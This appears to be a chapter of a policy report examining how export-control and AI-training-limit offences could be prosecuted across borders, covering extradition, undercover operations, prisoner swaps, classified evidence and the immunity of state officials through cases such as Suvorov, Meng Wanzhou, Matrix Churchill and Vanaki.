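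Civil fines are a better fit for carelessness, since they can give sellers a reason to check without sending anyone to prison. The 2004 proposal would also have softened a lower standard in two ways. First, an exporter could have reported a red flag and his explanation for it to BIS before shipping, and in most cases received an answer within 45 days. If BIS agreed with him, he would have been safe from enforcement over that red flag, unless he had withheld information. Second, the amount of checking required would have depended on the seller, with a manufacturer negotiating a special order having to do more than a distributor of standard goods. Under that approach, a shop selling one graphics card could take the customer's word, while the broker with 2,000 servers would at least have had to ask where the buyer planned to install them.

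## How are suspects abroad brought to court?

A US federal court cannot begin a trial without the defendant, so good evidence of what a broker knew is of little use while he stays in a country that will not hand him over. Prosecutors can request extradition, the formal handover of a suspect from one country to another. They can also wait for the suspect to travel, lure him abroad by deception, or catch him in an undercover sale. Meanwhile, they often keep the charges sealed.

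### An extradition that worked

Sweden extradited Alexander Suvorov, a Russian national, to the United States for allegedly running a procurement network that bought American electronic components through front companies in Hong Kong and sent them to Russia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested and Extradited to New York* (2026) dates the scheme from March 2022 to April 2023. The announcement doesn't mention AI chips, but some of the parts can be used in military radar and communication systems, according to The Insider's *Sweden extradites to the U.S. a Russian national* (2026).

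In December 2025, Sweden's security service arrested a Russian citizen accused of evading sanctions. An American court had issued a warrant for him that summer. The prosecutor general, the Supreme Court and the government all had to approve the extradition request, according to The Moscow Times' *Sweden Arrests Russian Citizen at U.S. Request Over Alleged Sanctions Evasion* (2026). The Supreme Court approved it in early September 2026, accepting that the United States had jurisdiction even though he had run his business from Hong Kong (Engstrand, 2026, *Sverige lämnar ut rysk medborgare till USA*).

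Sweden handed Suvorov over on 15 October, less than ten months after the arrest. He pleaded guilty to violating export controls within six weeks. Kommersant's *Россиянин Суворов признал вину в нарушении экспортного контроля США* (2026) reports that he will be sentenced on 29 March 2027 and faces up to twenty years. He will probably get much less. In 2024 a US judge sentenced Maxim Marchenko, another Russian, who had sold $1.6 million worth of displays to Russia while living in Hong Kong, to three years.

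The known American AI chip cases have so far relied on arrests inside the United States. Steven Chang, the Super Micro sales manager, remains out of reach in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Mainland China has no treaty either. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand do have treaties, and many of the chips passed through those countries, so a middleman there is easier to extradite than a buyer in mainland China.

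### A crime in both countries

Under the dual criminality rule, a state extradites a person only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. States usually also require the crime to be fairly serious. In Sweden it must carry at least a year in prison, although lesser crimes can be added to a request that includes a serious one.

Judges examine each charge separately. Sweden's Supreme Court (Högsta domstolen, 2026) considered Moldova's request to extradite a person suspected of human trafficking and forced labour. It found no obstacle to extradition for trafficking, but found one for forced labour because no Moldovan detention order covered that act.

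The American request to extradite Majid Kakavand failed because of this rule. He was an Iranian engineer who allegedly tricked American companies into selling electronics to his Malaysian firm, Evertop Services, and then sent the goods to Iran. French police arrested him in March 2009 when he arrived in Paris for a holiday. He faced fifteen American counts of conspiracy, smuggling, money laundering, fraud and false statements, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *French Court Delays Decision over Extradition of Majid Kakavand* (2010).

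France's armaments agency examined the goods, including capacitors, resistors, sensors and connectors, and concluded that they were not dual-use. Export Law Blog's *France Refuses U.S. Extradition Request in Export Case* (2010) explains that exporting them to Iran therefore broke no French law. Fox News reported that even the French state prosecutor opposed the extradition. The court refused it on 5 May 2010, and Kakavand flew home that week. He had spent six months in jail and had then been required to stay in Paris until the ruling.

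American prosecutors avoided this problem in the case of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, by charging her with fraud. Canadian police arrested her at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018. The case arose from US sanctions on Iran, and Canada had no equivalent sanctions by then. Prosecutors alleged that she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's control of a company that did business in Iran, exposing the bank to American penalties.

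Meng's lawyers argued that the alleged lie could harm the bank only because of American sanctions, so the conduct would not have been a crime in Canada. The judge, Heather Holmes, rejected this argument in May 2020. Lying to a bank in a way that puts its money at risk is fraud in Canada, and she held that a Canadian court may consider foreign law to understand where the risk comes from. Holmes never made a final ruling on the extradition. In September 2021 Meng signed a deferred prosecution agreement in which she accepted the main facts without pleading guilty, and she flew to China the same day. An American judge dismissed the charges in December 2022.

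A fraud charge may also be the safest way to extradite a chip smuggler, because lying to a supplier about the end user is much more likely than an export violation to be a crime in both countries. Export lists overlap where countries base theirs on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree which dual-use goods to control, and many do. Export Law Blog's *U.S. Seeks to Extradite German for Iran Shipments* noted that a request for a man who had exported valves and gauges would depend on whether Germany's version of the list included them. But the United States wrote its 2022 chip controls on its own, so a foreign judge may find no local rule that covers an H100 chip. Singapore's prosecutors chose a fraud charge for their own chip case.

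### Other limits on extradition

Under the rule of specialty, a state that receives a suspect may try him only for the offences for which he was extradited. Switzerland used the rule to keep a treason charge out of Gotthard Lerch's German trial. The US Supreme Court enforced it in 1886 for William Rauscher, a ship's officer whom Britain had surrendered on a charge of murdering a sailor. The court ruled that he could not be punished for cruelty to the same man instead. If investigators find evidence of other crimes on a suspect's laptop after his extradition, prosecutors normally need the surrendering state's consent to add those charges.

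Most states also refuse to extradite people for political offences, of which treason and espionage are the classic examples. This rule could have protected Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security whom Belgian police arrested in 2018. American prosecutors charged him with economic espionage and trying to steal trade secrets from aviation companies. Stealing from a company looks much more like an ordinary crime than spying on a government, and Belgium extradited him. A chip broker could argue that export controls are a tool of the rivalry between the United States and China, but courts generally look at what the suspect did, and selling servers for profit is hard to present as a political act.

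Many countries won't extradite their own citizens. China and Russia never do, and Germany extradites them only to other EU states and international courts. Sweden's ban on extraditing its citizens can also protect foreigners. In the Swedish Supreme Court's *Union citizen is not extradited to third country*, an EU citizen who had lived in Sweden for more than ten years argued that he should have the same protection as a Swede. If a state refuses extradition because the suspect is its citizen, some treaties require it to prosecute the suspect itself.

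### Waiting, luring and undercover sales

A suspect is usually safe from arrest in his home country, so prosecutors often wait for him to travel. In July 2025, police in Milan arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man accused of hacking American universities to steal COVID-19 research. Italy extradited him to Texas the following April, according to Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* (2026). A sealed indictment helps because a suspect who knows about the charges can avoid countries that cooperate with the United States.

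Luring means tricking a suspect into travelling to a place where he can be arrested. The FBI did this with Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had been cultivating an engineer at GE Aviation, a jet engine maker, and asking him for technical files. The engineer began working with the FBI and told Xu that he would be in Europe on business. Police arrested Xu in April 2018 when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes him as the first Chinese intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States for trial.

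American customs agents used a lure and an undercover sale to catch Amir Hossein Ardebili, who bought military equipment for the Iranian government. WHYY's *5 years for Iranian weapons smuggler* recounts that he contacted a supposed arms dealer in Philadelphia that the agents were running. After a three-year operation, they drew him to Tbilisi, Georgia, to close a deal. Georgian authorities arrested him in October 2007 and extradited him three months later.

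He pleaded guilty in May 2008, but the court kept the plea secret until late 2009, which presumably gave investigators time to pursue his contacts. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, he admitted fourteen counts and was sentenced to five years in prison. An undercover sale produces much better evidence than an ordinary investigation because the suspect tells an agent what he wants and how he plans to hide it.

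The United States has never caught Li Fangwei, a Chinese metals trader known as Karl Lee, whom American officials accuse of supplying Iran's missile programme for years. The Manhattan district attorney charged him in 2009, and federal prosecutors did so in 2014. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Prosecutors seized almost $7 million that they traced to his front companies. Publishing the charges and the reward warned banks and suppliers about him, but it also gave him reason not to travel.

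### How courts treat kidnapping and deception

American courts rarely consider how a defendant was brought before them. In *Ker v. Illinois* (1886), a private detective went to Peru with extradition papers for a man accused of theft, but kidnapped him instead of presenting them. The Supreme Court allowed the trial. In *Frisbie v. Collins* (1952), it also allowed the trial of a murder suspect who said that Michigan police had beaten him and taken him from Chicago by force.

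*United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992) went further because Mexico had an extradition treaty with the United States and had protested the suspect's abduction. He was a Mexican doctor accused of helping to torture a US Drug Enforcement Administration agent, and men paid by the agency had abducted him. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the treaty did not forbid abduction, so he could be tried. The trial judge then acquitted him for lack of evidence.

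The Supreme Court decided *Ker* on the same day as Rauscher's case. Oddly, the two rulings together let suspects object to extra charges if another state handed them over lawfully, but not if agents kidnapped them.

British judges are stricter about how suspects are brought to court. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a man wanted for fraud who said the police had arranged for South Africa to put him on a plane to London, bypassing extradition. The Lords held that an English court should refuse to try him if this was true.

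Luring a suspect by deception, without force, does not always prevent extradition, even in Europe. In 2003 an informant working for the FBI persuaded a Yemeni cleric, Mohammed al-Moayad, to fly to Frankfurt, where German police arrested him. Germany's Constitutional Court allowed his extradition to the United States because it found no general rule of international law against luring a suspect by trickery alone. But the US Justice Department's manual warns that some countries refuse to extradite a person who arrived because of a lure, and that others see luring someone from their territory as a violation of their sovereignty. Prosecutors must consult the department's international office before they try it.

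A defendant caught in an undercover sale can also claim entrapment, meaning that the state's agents created the crime. In the United States, this defence succeeds only if agents induced the crime and the prosecution cannot prove that the defendant was already willing to commit it. Ardebili would have had little chance with this defence, since he had approached the fake dealer himself. He had also acquired thousands of components for Iran before his arrest, according to Ynet's *Iranian man gets 5 years in arms smuggling case*.

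The European Court of Human Rights puts more weight on what the police did. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two undercover officers asked a man with no criminal record to find them heroin, and he did. The court held that his trial was unfair because the officers had incited the crime instead of investigating it passively. When police incite a crime, European judges must exclude the evidence or stop the case. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether the defendant was willing.

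An agent who answers a broker's request for smuggled H200s would probably be safe under either approach. An agent who calls an honest reseller and offers double the market price would take a bigger risk in Europe. An American prosecutor could argue that the reseller's quick acceptance proved he was willing all along.

### Protests, detentions and swaps

A government nearly always protests when another country arrests one of its citizens for serving its interests. China called the charges against Xu Yanjun fabricated. After Suvorov's extradition, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman said Moscow would use every means to protect his rights, according to *В Минюсте США объявили об экстрадиции из Швеции россиянина Александра Суворова* (Petrov, 2026).

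Detaining a foreigner in return is far more effective than a protest. The table lists five cases in which prisoners on both sides went free at about the same time. The governments did not always admit to a deal.

| Suspect | Held in | Prisoners on the other side | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majid Kakavand | France | Clotilde Reiss, a French academic, in Iran | He left France on 7 May 2010; she got home nine days later |
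| Meng Wanzhou | Canada | Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, Canadians, in China | All three flew home on 24 September 2021 |
| Jalal Rohollahnejad | France | Roland Marchal, a French academic, in Iran | Both went free in March 2020 |
| Xu Yanjun | United States | Three Americans in China | All went free in November 2024 |
| Mohammad Abedini | Italy | Cecilia Sala, an Italian journalist, in Iran | She went free on 8 January 2025 and he did four days later |

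The country that makes the arrest often suffers the consequences of another country's prosecution. Canada had no case of its own against Meng, but China detained Kovrig and Spavor nine days after her arrest and held them for 1,019 days. President Trump made Canada's position harder by saying he might intervene in her case if doing so helped him get a trade deal with China, which let her lawyers argue that the case was political.

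Italy quickly gave way to pressure from Iran over Mohammad Abedini, an Iranian engineer wanted by the United States. Italian police arrested him at a Milan airport on 16 December 2024. American prosecutors said that his company made the navigation system of a drone that had killed three US soldiers in Jordan. Three days after the arrest, Iran detained Cecilia Sala, an Italian journalist. After her release, Italy's justice minister asked the court to free Abedini, arguing that the alleged breach of American sanctions law matched no crime in Italy. That argument is doubtful because Italy punishes unlicensed exports of dual-use goods. The timing also suggests that the government had already decided to free him and used dual criminality as a convenient reason.

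A French court had already approved Rohollahnejad's extradition over alleged exports of military technology to Iran when France released him. A later update to Lincy (2019), *Extradition of Iranian Engineer, Suspected of Missile-Related Procurement, Moves Forward*, records that the United States accused France of breaking its treaty obligations by releasing him. The United States also makes such trades. It sent Xu home about six and a half years after his arrest, although he had been sentenced to twenty years. In January 2016, it gave clemency to seven Iranians, most of them accused or convicted of breaking sanctions or export laws, and dropped its cases against fourteen others whose extradition it thought unlikely.

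These prosecutions still had some effect. Xu spent years in prison, and Kakavand lost more than a year even though he won. The Export Law Blog suggested that the United States probably did not expect to win such cases and mainly wanted to warn other exporters. The warning is probably weakest for people who matter to a government, since they can hope for a prisoner swap, while a broker like Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a small trading firm in Texas, cannot.

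### What an AI agreement would need

If states agreed to limit AI training, each of them would have to make the same conduct a crime in its own law. Otherwise their courts would refuse extradition, as in the Kakavand decision. The offences could have different names, since judges compare the conduct, but the limits would have to match. Suppose one member prohibited unlicensed training above 10^25 FLOP and another set its limit at 10^26. If an engineer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP for an unlicensed training run in the first country and then moved to the second, the second country could not extradite him because its law would not treat his conduct as a crime.

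The penalty also matters, because an offence punishable only by a fine, like breaches of the EU's AI Act, would fall below Sweden's one-year threshold. Members would also need to pass their laws before the acts they want to prosecute. When Spain asked Britain to extradite the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, the House of Lords ruled in 1999 that the acts must have been crimes in Britain when they took place, which removed most of the charges.

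A training run can involve engineers in one country, chips in a second and a company in a third. Sweden accepted American jurisdiction over a business run from Hong Kong, but another country's courts might not, so the agreement should state which members may prosecute. It could also serve as an extradition treaty between members that have none, as the UN conventions on drugs and corruption can. It could rule out the argument that illegal training is a political offence exempt from extradition. Members that refuse to surrender their own citizens would have to try them at home.

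Retaliation is harder to address in a treaty, because in countries such as Sweden and Italy the government can still block an extradition that the courts have approved. Members could promise to respond together when an outside state detains someone in return for an arrest, so that the arresting country does not face the pressure alone, as Canada largely did. They could do little about a suspect who stays in a country outside the agreement, especially one who works for its government and might claim immunity even if caught.

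## Can secret intelligence be used as evidence?

Even a suspect in custody may go free if the best evidence against him is secret. Governments often learn of hidden weapons programmes from spies, intercepted messages or another country's intelligence service. Using that material in court can expose an informant or reveal whose calls an agency is listening to. But the accused has a right to see the evidence against him and challenge it. Secrecy can also keep him from seeing intelligence that would help his defence.

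### The American procedure

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly to stop graymail, in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the case. To see how the Act works, suppose the NSA has recorded the hypothetical broker's customer telling a colleague that the broker doesn't know about the Chinese parent company. Prosecutors would normally have to disclose the recording because it helps the broker's defense, but doing so would reveal that the NSA listens to the customer's calls.

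Prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defence present, to let them delete the sensitive parts of a recording, provide a summary instead, or admit the fact that the recording would prove. The judge can also restrict who sees the material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), defence lawyers generally need a security clearance to participate fully in such a case. They are sometimes forbidden to tell their client what they have read. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) explains that an appeals court accepted such a restriction in a case over the bombing of US embassies in East Africa.

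If the defence expects to reveal classified information, it must give written notice before the trial, or the judge may exclude the information. The judge then holds a hearing to decide, item by item and with written reasons, what the defence may use. The hearing is private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one could reveal classified information.

The government can respond by offering a substitute for an item, such as a summary. OpenJurist's *Classified Information Procedures Act* requires the judge to accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". A statement that the customer had described the broker as unaware might pass this test, unless the broker's lawyers needed the exact words or the speaker's name.

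If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still block disclosure, but the judge must then dismiss the charges unless dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. If it would not, the judge can instead drop some of the charges, exclude a witness's testimony or decide the disputed point against the government. A ruling that the broker did not know about the parent company would probably end the case against him. The government can appeal immediately and, if it loses, withdraw its objection to disclosure.

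Prosecutors can use edited versions of their own evidence too, as a court allowed in the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of leaking secrets. But they can't show the jury more than they show the defendant. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that prosecutors had violated the rights of Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, a terrorism defendant, by doing this, but it upheld his conviction because the other evidence was so strong.

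The government often avoids the problem by not prosecuting. When the Justice Department drops a case because prosecuting it might expose secrets, it must record its reasons and report the decision to congressional committees.

### Public interest immunity and Matrix Churchill

In Britain, a minister can sign a public interest immunity certificate to ask a court to let the government withhold documents because their release would harm the public interest. The judge makes the final decision. British law also bars most intercepted calls and messages from criminal trials, so neither side could normally use a British recording like the one in the broker's case.

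The best-known certificates concerned Matrix Churchill, a machine tool maker in Coventry. Customs prosecuted three of its executives, Paul Henderson, Peter Allen and Trevor Abraham, for selling Iraq equipment to make arms. They had allegedly obtained export licences by hiding the equipment's military purpose. Henderson had been an informant for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and had given his contact a bundle of blueprints in October 1989. Customs asked the agency about this, and it did not consider his help a reason to drop the case.

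Several ministers signed certificates. Michael Heseltine, the trade minister, at first refused, saying that "no rational person" would want to withhold the documents, according to The Irish Times' *Sir Nicholas Lyell*. He signed reluctantly on the advice of Lyell, the Attorney General, who later admitted that he had not read all the papers himself. The judge read them and overruled the certificates in October 1992. The Herald's *The spy who took his revenge* gives some of the credit to a Mr Gutteridge, an informant for the domestic intelligence service MI5, who agreed to help Henderson after the prosecution dropped him as a witness.

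Statewatch's *Public interest immunity* reports that the defence received hundreds of documents, which revealed that government agencies had known about the sales and encouraged them. The trial began on 12 October and lasted nearly four weeks. The prosecution asked for acquittals after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, gave testimony that contradicted his earlier statements. The case depended on the men having deceived the government, but officials already knew about the sales.

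Lyell told Parliament that the trial had been fair because the judge had seen every document (Hansard, 1996). Sir Richard Scott's official inquiry found no cover-up, according to HM Customs & Excise's *Disclosure of Documents to the Defence* (1996). However, Scott blamed Lyell for not telling the judge about Heseltine's objection (The Independent, *Ministers' decision prevented change in guidelines being revealed to MPs*).

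The judge prevented an unfair trial, but Henderson had the unusual advantage of knowing that MI6 had a file on him. A chip broker whose sales an intelligence agency had secretly watched would not know what to ask for, and would have to rely on the prosecution to find the file and show it to the judge.

### German practice and the Vanaki case

In Germany, the government can issue a blocking declaration to keep files or a witness out of a trial. The Federal Court of Justice considered the consequences of such withholding in 2004, in the case of Mounir el Motassadeq. A Hamburg court had convicted el Motassadeq, a Moroccan, of helping the hijackers of 11 September 2001. His lawyers wanted evidence from Ramzi Binalshibh, a suspect in American custody. The United States refused access to him, and Germany withheld records of his interrogation, citing a secrecy agreement with the CIA, according to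 OODA Loop's *Germany withholds Sept. 11 suspect's evidence in trial of alleged co-plotter*.

According to a summary of the ruling in the German law journal HRRS, the court held that the state's need for secrecy must not disadvantage the accused. If the government withholds evidence that might have cleared him, judges must weigh the rest with special caution and, if necessary, give him the benefit of the doubt. They need not assume that the missing witness would have supported him. The court quashed the conviction, but after further proceedings Motassadeq received the same fifteen-year sentence in 2007.

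The German remedy is milder than the American one because it lets the trial continue. In *Mounir El Motassadeq*, Kost (2007) argues that stopping the case would have been better. The German approach assumes that officials who withhold evidence are subject to German law, but American officials are not.

A German intelligence service can also give a court a written statement so that its sources don't have to testify. The foreign intelligence service, the BND, did so in the case described in *The Trials of the German-Iranian Trader Mohsen Vanaki* (Albright and Walrond, 2009). In 2007 Vanaki allegedly arranged the sale of two Russian high-speed cameras to Iran for a commission of 30,630 euros. Such cameras can film the explosive tests used in developing a nuclear bomb. He also tried to buy about 100 American radiation detectors, and allegedly discussed with an Iranian contact which false purpose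 would convince German officials. Vanaki suggested agriculture or medicine, but his contact chose the cement industry.

The case depended on whether Iran was developing nuclear weapons at the time. The BND saw strong signs that it was. Vanaki's lawyers cited a 2007 estimate in which American intelligence agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by the middle of that year. A Frankfurt court preferred the American estimate, called the BND's assessment "extremely vague" and dismissed the charges in August 2008.

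The Federal Court of Justice reversed this decision in March 2009. By then the BND had submitted a second report, which compared Iran's purchases with those of Pakistan and North Korea. The judges pointed out that the American estimate was not proof either. To order a trial, however, they only had to find a conviction sufficiently likely.

*Decision Reached on Vanaki Case*, by Albright and Walrond, reports that the trial judges needed firmer proof and could not tell from the conflicting intelligence whether Iran had a weapons programme. The judges convicted Vanaki anyway, because a university expert testified that the cameras had no practical use outside nuclear weapons development. That claim may have been too strong, since Albright and Walrond note that such cameras also have civilian uses. But the court could question the expert, but not the BND's sources. Vanaki received a 22-month suspended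 sentence and had to pay 5,000 euros. Prosecutors, who wanted three years and four months, appealed.

### Lerch's first trial

Gotthard Lerch, who supplied the pipework for Libya's centrifuges, first went on trial in Mannheim in March 2006. His lawyers complained that they had not seen all the prosecution's documents and asked for new judges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market*. They also said the court had forbidden them to take notes on secret files and had not made clear whether they could use the files in court (JURIST, *Nuclear secrets trial begins for German engineer*, 2006). A lawyer can hardly cross-examine an expert about a complicated engineering file without notes on it.

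The trial stopped that July, and accounts of the reason differ. DW reported that the court had found the government had withheld documents. Another DW report, *Nuclear Advice*, blamed the Swiss authorities for shredding bomb plans that the defence regarded as evidence. That explanation cannot be right, because the Swiss government did not order the destruction until November 2007.

A leaked cable, US Embassy Berlin's *German Court to Resume Trial Against A.Q. Khan-Linked Defendant Gotthard Lerch* (2007), attributes the trial's halt to doubts about the court's jurisdiction and to unanswered requests for foreign evidence. Its sources include court officials, who insisted that they had only suspended the trial. The withheld documents may still have contributed, since the defence had complained about access from the start.

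The court released Lerch on bail, and the case moved to Stuttgart, where he eventually pleaded guilty. German officials had tried to get information from South Africa informally, but one of them admitted to the embassy that a German court probably could not have used it.

### The destruction of the Tinner files

The Swiss government destroyed evidence in the case of the Tinners, the Swiss family that supplied Khan's network and later worked for the CIA. American officials had pressed Switzerland to treat the family leniently and not to prosecute the CIA agents who had operated there. In 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, agreed not to pursue the agents and secretly ordered most of the evidence destroyed. According to Albright and Rietz, officials destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives, including material on the family's work for the CIA.

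The government later explained that the files included nuclear weapon designs that terrorists might obtain. Albright and Rietz believe the government also hoped the prosecution would collapse. Security may justify destroying the designs, but it is a poor reason to destroy company accounts.

The case survived because officials had overlooked some copies of the documents in Swiss archives, and foreign governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held others. Once the destruction order became public and a parliamentary committee criticised it, the government would have found it hard to destroy the copies as they turned up.

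Secrecy also weakened the Tinners' request for leniency. They refused to describe their work for the CIA in detail, and the United States gave the court no legal assistance. The judges therefore could not tell how much the family had helped break up the network.

### Intelligence as a lead

An intelligence agency can instead tip off investigators, who then gather evidence they can show in court. If an intercepted call mentions a warehouse, customs officers can search the building. A jury can see their photographs and hear their testimony while the call stays secret. The interception of the *BBC China*, the freighter carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, similarly used secret information to obtain physical evidence.

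A German case from 2026 involves both secret intelligence and material seized by the authorities. SOFX's *BND Penetrated Russian Procurement Network Operating Inside German Firm* (2026) reports that the BND infiltrated the internal network of a Russian company that was secretly running Global Trade, a trading firm in Lübeck. The firm allegedly supplied at least 24 Russian defence contractors. After a four-year investigation, the authorities arrested a man identified as Nikita S. and seized more material the same morning. The Greek Courier (2026) reported that in May he was in custody while prosecutors gathered evidence for an indictment. Prosecutors will find it much easier to present an invoice from the Lübeck office than a message that the BND copied in Moscow.

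Some agencies also hide the tip itself, a practice called parallel construction. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on leads from intercepts and informants, and told agents to leave its role out of reports and testimony. Agents then recreated the investigation as if it had begun with, for example, a traffic stop. Defence lawyers cannot argue that surveillance was illegal, or that an informant entrapped their client, if they don't know about the surveillance or the informant. The prosecutor may not know about them either, and so may fail to disclose information that would help the accused.

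Defenders reply that police also protect ordinary informants, and that juries convict only on evidence they have seen. This is a fair answer to the worry that people will be convicted on secret evidence, but it does not help a defendant whose best argument is in the hidden file. Telling the judge privately how the case began would reduce the problem without exposing the source.

### Evidence under an AI agreement

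States that agreed to limit AI training would need ways to check on each other, and much of the evidence from those checks would be easier to use in court than a spy's report.

| Material | What it could show | Main difficulty in court | What the agreement could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A data centre's size, cooling equipment and power lines | Military images reveal a satellite's abilities; no image shows what the chips compute | Use of commercial or less detailed images |
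| Power records | How much electricity the site used, and when | Running a finished model uses power too | A duty on utilities to keep records and certify copies |
| Chip registries | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Entries may be false or out of date | Spot checks and a log of every change |
| Inspectors' findings | What inspectors saw, measured and copied | Confidentiality rules or immunity may prevent testimony | Advance consent to testimony |
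| Whistleblower testimony | Who ordered the training and what they knew | The witness may be an accomplice or fear retaliation | Protection, and release from secrecy contracts |

Power records, for example, would leave a prosecutor with much still to prove. Suppose the agreement banned unlicensed training above 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 30,000 of them working at 40% of that speed would reach the limit in about 97 days. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, they would draw roughly 38 megawatts. The electricity company could prove that the site used this much power, but not that the chips were training a model, since they could have spent those 97 days answering chatbot users' questions. The prosecutor would also need computer logs or a witness from inside the company that ran the chips.

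Inspectors' findings have already contributed to a criminal case. The IAEA told German prosecutors that Lerch had helped to supply Libya, and the Stuttgart court referred to the agency's statement that the pipework was meant for Libya, as Arms Control Today reported. But IAEA officials have immunity for their official work, so they testify only if the agency agrees. An AI inspectorate would have to let its staff answer questions in court. Otherwise a judge might reject their reports, as the German court rejected written testimony from Khan's paymaster.

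The agreement would also need rules on intelligence that members share with each other. An intelligence service usually shares a report on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. Members could promise to say at the outset whether a court may use the material, and to offer a summary if it may not. They could also accept deadlines for answering requests and a ban on destroying evidence. Files too dangerous to copy freely, such as the weights of a prohibited model, could go into a sealed store that judges and approved experts could visit.

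A member might release only the evidence that incriminates a rival's company, so the duty to share should include anything that helps the accused. If a member refuses to share such evidence, the court should be able to discount that member's other evidence or end the case.

The wording of the offence would affect how much secret evidence prosecutors needed. The judges in Vanaki's case had to consider whether a whole country was secretly developing nuclear weapons, and the intelligence services disagreed. If the crime were training a model above the limit without a licence, prosecutors could focus on one data centre and the people who ran it.

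## Can a government's own scientists and officials be tried?

A foreign court may have to release people who run a forbidden data centre for a government, however strong the evidence against them. International law gives state officials immunity from foreign criminal courts because one state may not judge another, and a state can act only through people. This immunity stops certain courts from trying officials but doesn't make their conduct lawful.

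### Personal and functional immunity

Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have personal immunity, which blocks every foreign prosecution while they hold office, even for private acts. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in its 2002 *Arrest Warrant* judgment. A Belgian judge had issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that allegedly incited violence against Tutsis. The court held that Belgium had violated his immunity just by issuing and circulating the warrant, even though the charges included crimes against humanity.

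Governments sometimes avoid a foreign leader's immunity from prosecution by refusing to recognise him as leader. The United States charged Nicolás Maduro with drug crimes in 2020, when he governed Venezuela but the US no longer recognised him as president. US forces seized him in Caracas in January 2026 and took him to New York to face the charges.

Scientists and engineers have to rely on functional immunity, which protects state officials only for "acts performed in an official capacity" (draft rule quoted in ICLRC's *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction (ILC)*, 2025). This immunity lasts for life because the acts remain the state's after the official retires. A retired weapons designer could claim it for his official design work, but not for privately selling copies of the designs.

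### Who counts as an official

The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 lawyers that drafts rules for states to consider, defines a state official as anyone who represents the state or exercises state functions. Fife (2026), in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, reports that the drafting committee discussed whether this was too broad. The committee considered requiring both conditions but decided that either was enough, so a person's work matters more than his job title.

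A ministry scientist who trains a model for the army easily fits the definition. An employee of a state-owned laboratory has a good claim if the laboratory was doing the same military work, but a poor one if it was building a chatbot to sell. American courts drew a similar line between governmental and commercial activity in the case of Halkbank, a Turkish state bank.

It is harder to determine whether contractors have immunity. A contractor who runs a military computing centre could claim to exercise a state function, but one who only delivers its cooling equipment could not. US prosecutors say that Xu Zewei, whom Italy extradited in April 2026, worked for a private company while hacking for Chinese intelligence. His private employment would give a court a reason to doubt any claim to immunity, but the Commission's definition does not require a government salary.

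A private company that follows government orders has the weakest claim to immunity. When WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli firm that sells spyware to governments, for hacking about 1,400 users, NSO argued that it was immune because it had acted for foreign states. An American appeals court rejected this defence in 2021 because the company was not part of a state. That was a civil case against a company, so it does not settle what would happen to an individual engineer in a criminal court.

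### The crimes without immunity

The Commission's most disputed proposal, draft Article 7, would remove functional immunity for certain crimes. It originally listed genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. *Second report on immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (Grossman Guiloff, 2025) recommended adding aggression, slavery and the slave trade, and the Commission did so. The list does not include proliferation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or the means to make them.

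The International Law Commission's *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* records an earlier proposal that would also have denied immunity for corruption and some crimes causing injury or damage. The Commission has since kept to a narrower class of offences. Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026) explains that it left out terrorism, human trafficking and piracy, mostly because it saw them as transnational crimes. States agree to suppress such crimes through their own laws, whereas international law itself makes individuals liable for genocide. Oyarzábal (2025), in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, reports the view that the list should include only crimes for which international law itself makes individuals liable.

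Nuclear smuggling would probably count as a transnational crime, and so would illegal AI training if a treaty required its members to punish it. Grossman Guiloff wanted the commentary to say that the list of crimes is open to additions, but a new crime would have to meet the same criteria. The International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3722nd meeting* (2025) shows that members also discussed the lack of an agreed definition as a reason to omit terrorism from it. Unauthorised AI training has no agreed definition either.

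Many governments object to any list of exceptions to functional immunity. Russia and the United Arab Emirates say that existing law contains no such exceptions, and Singapore sees no clear trend towards them. But Austria and Spain consider the exceptions part of customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do because they believe they are legally obliged to. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that functional immunity does not protect officials, whatever their rank, from prosecution for international crimes, and the German parliament made the rule statute law that June.

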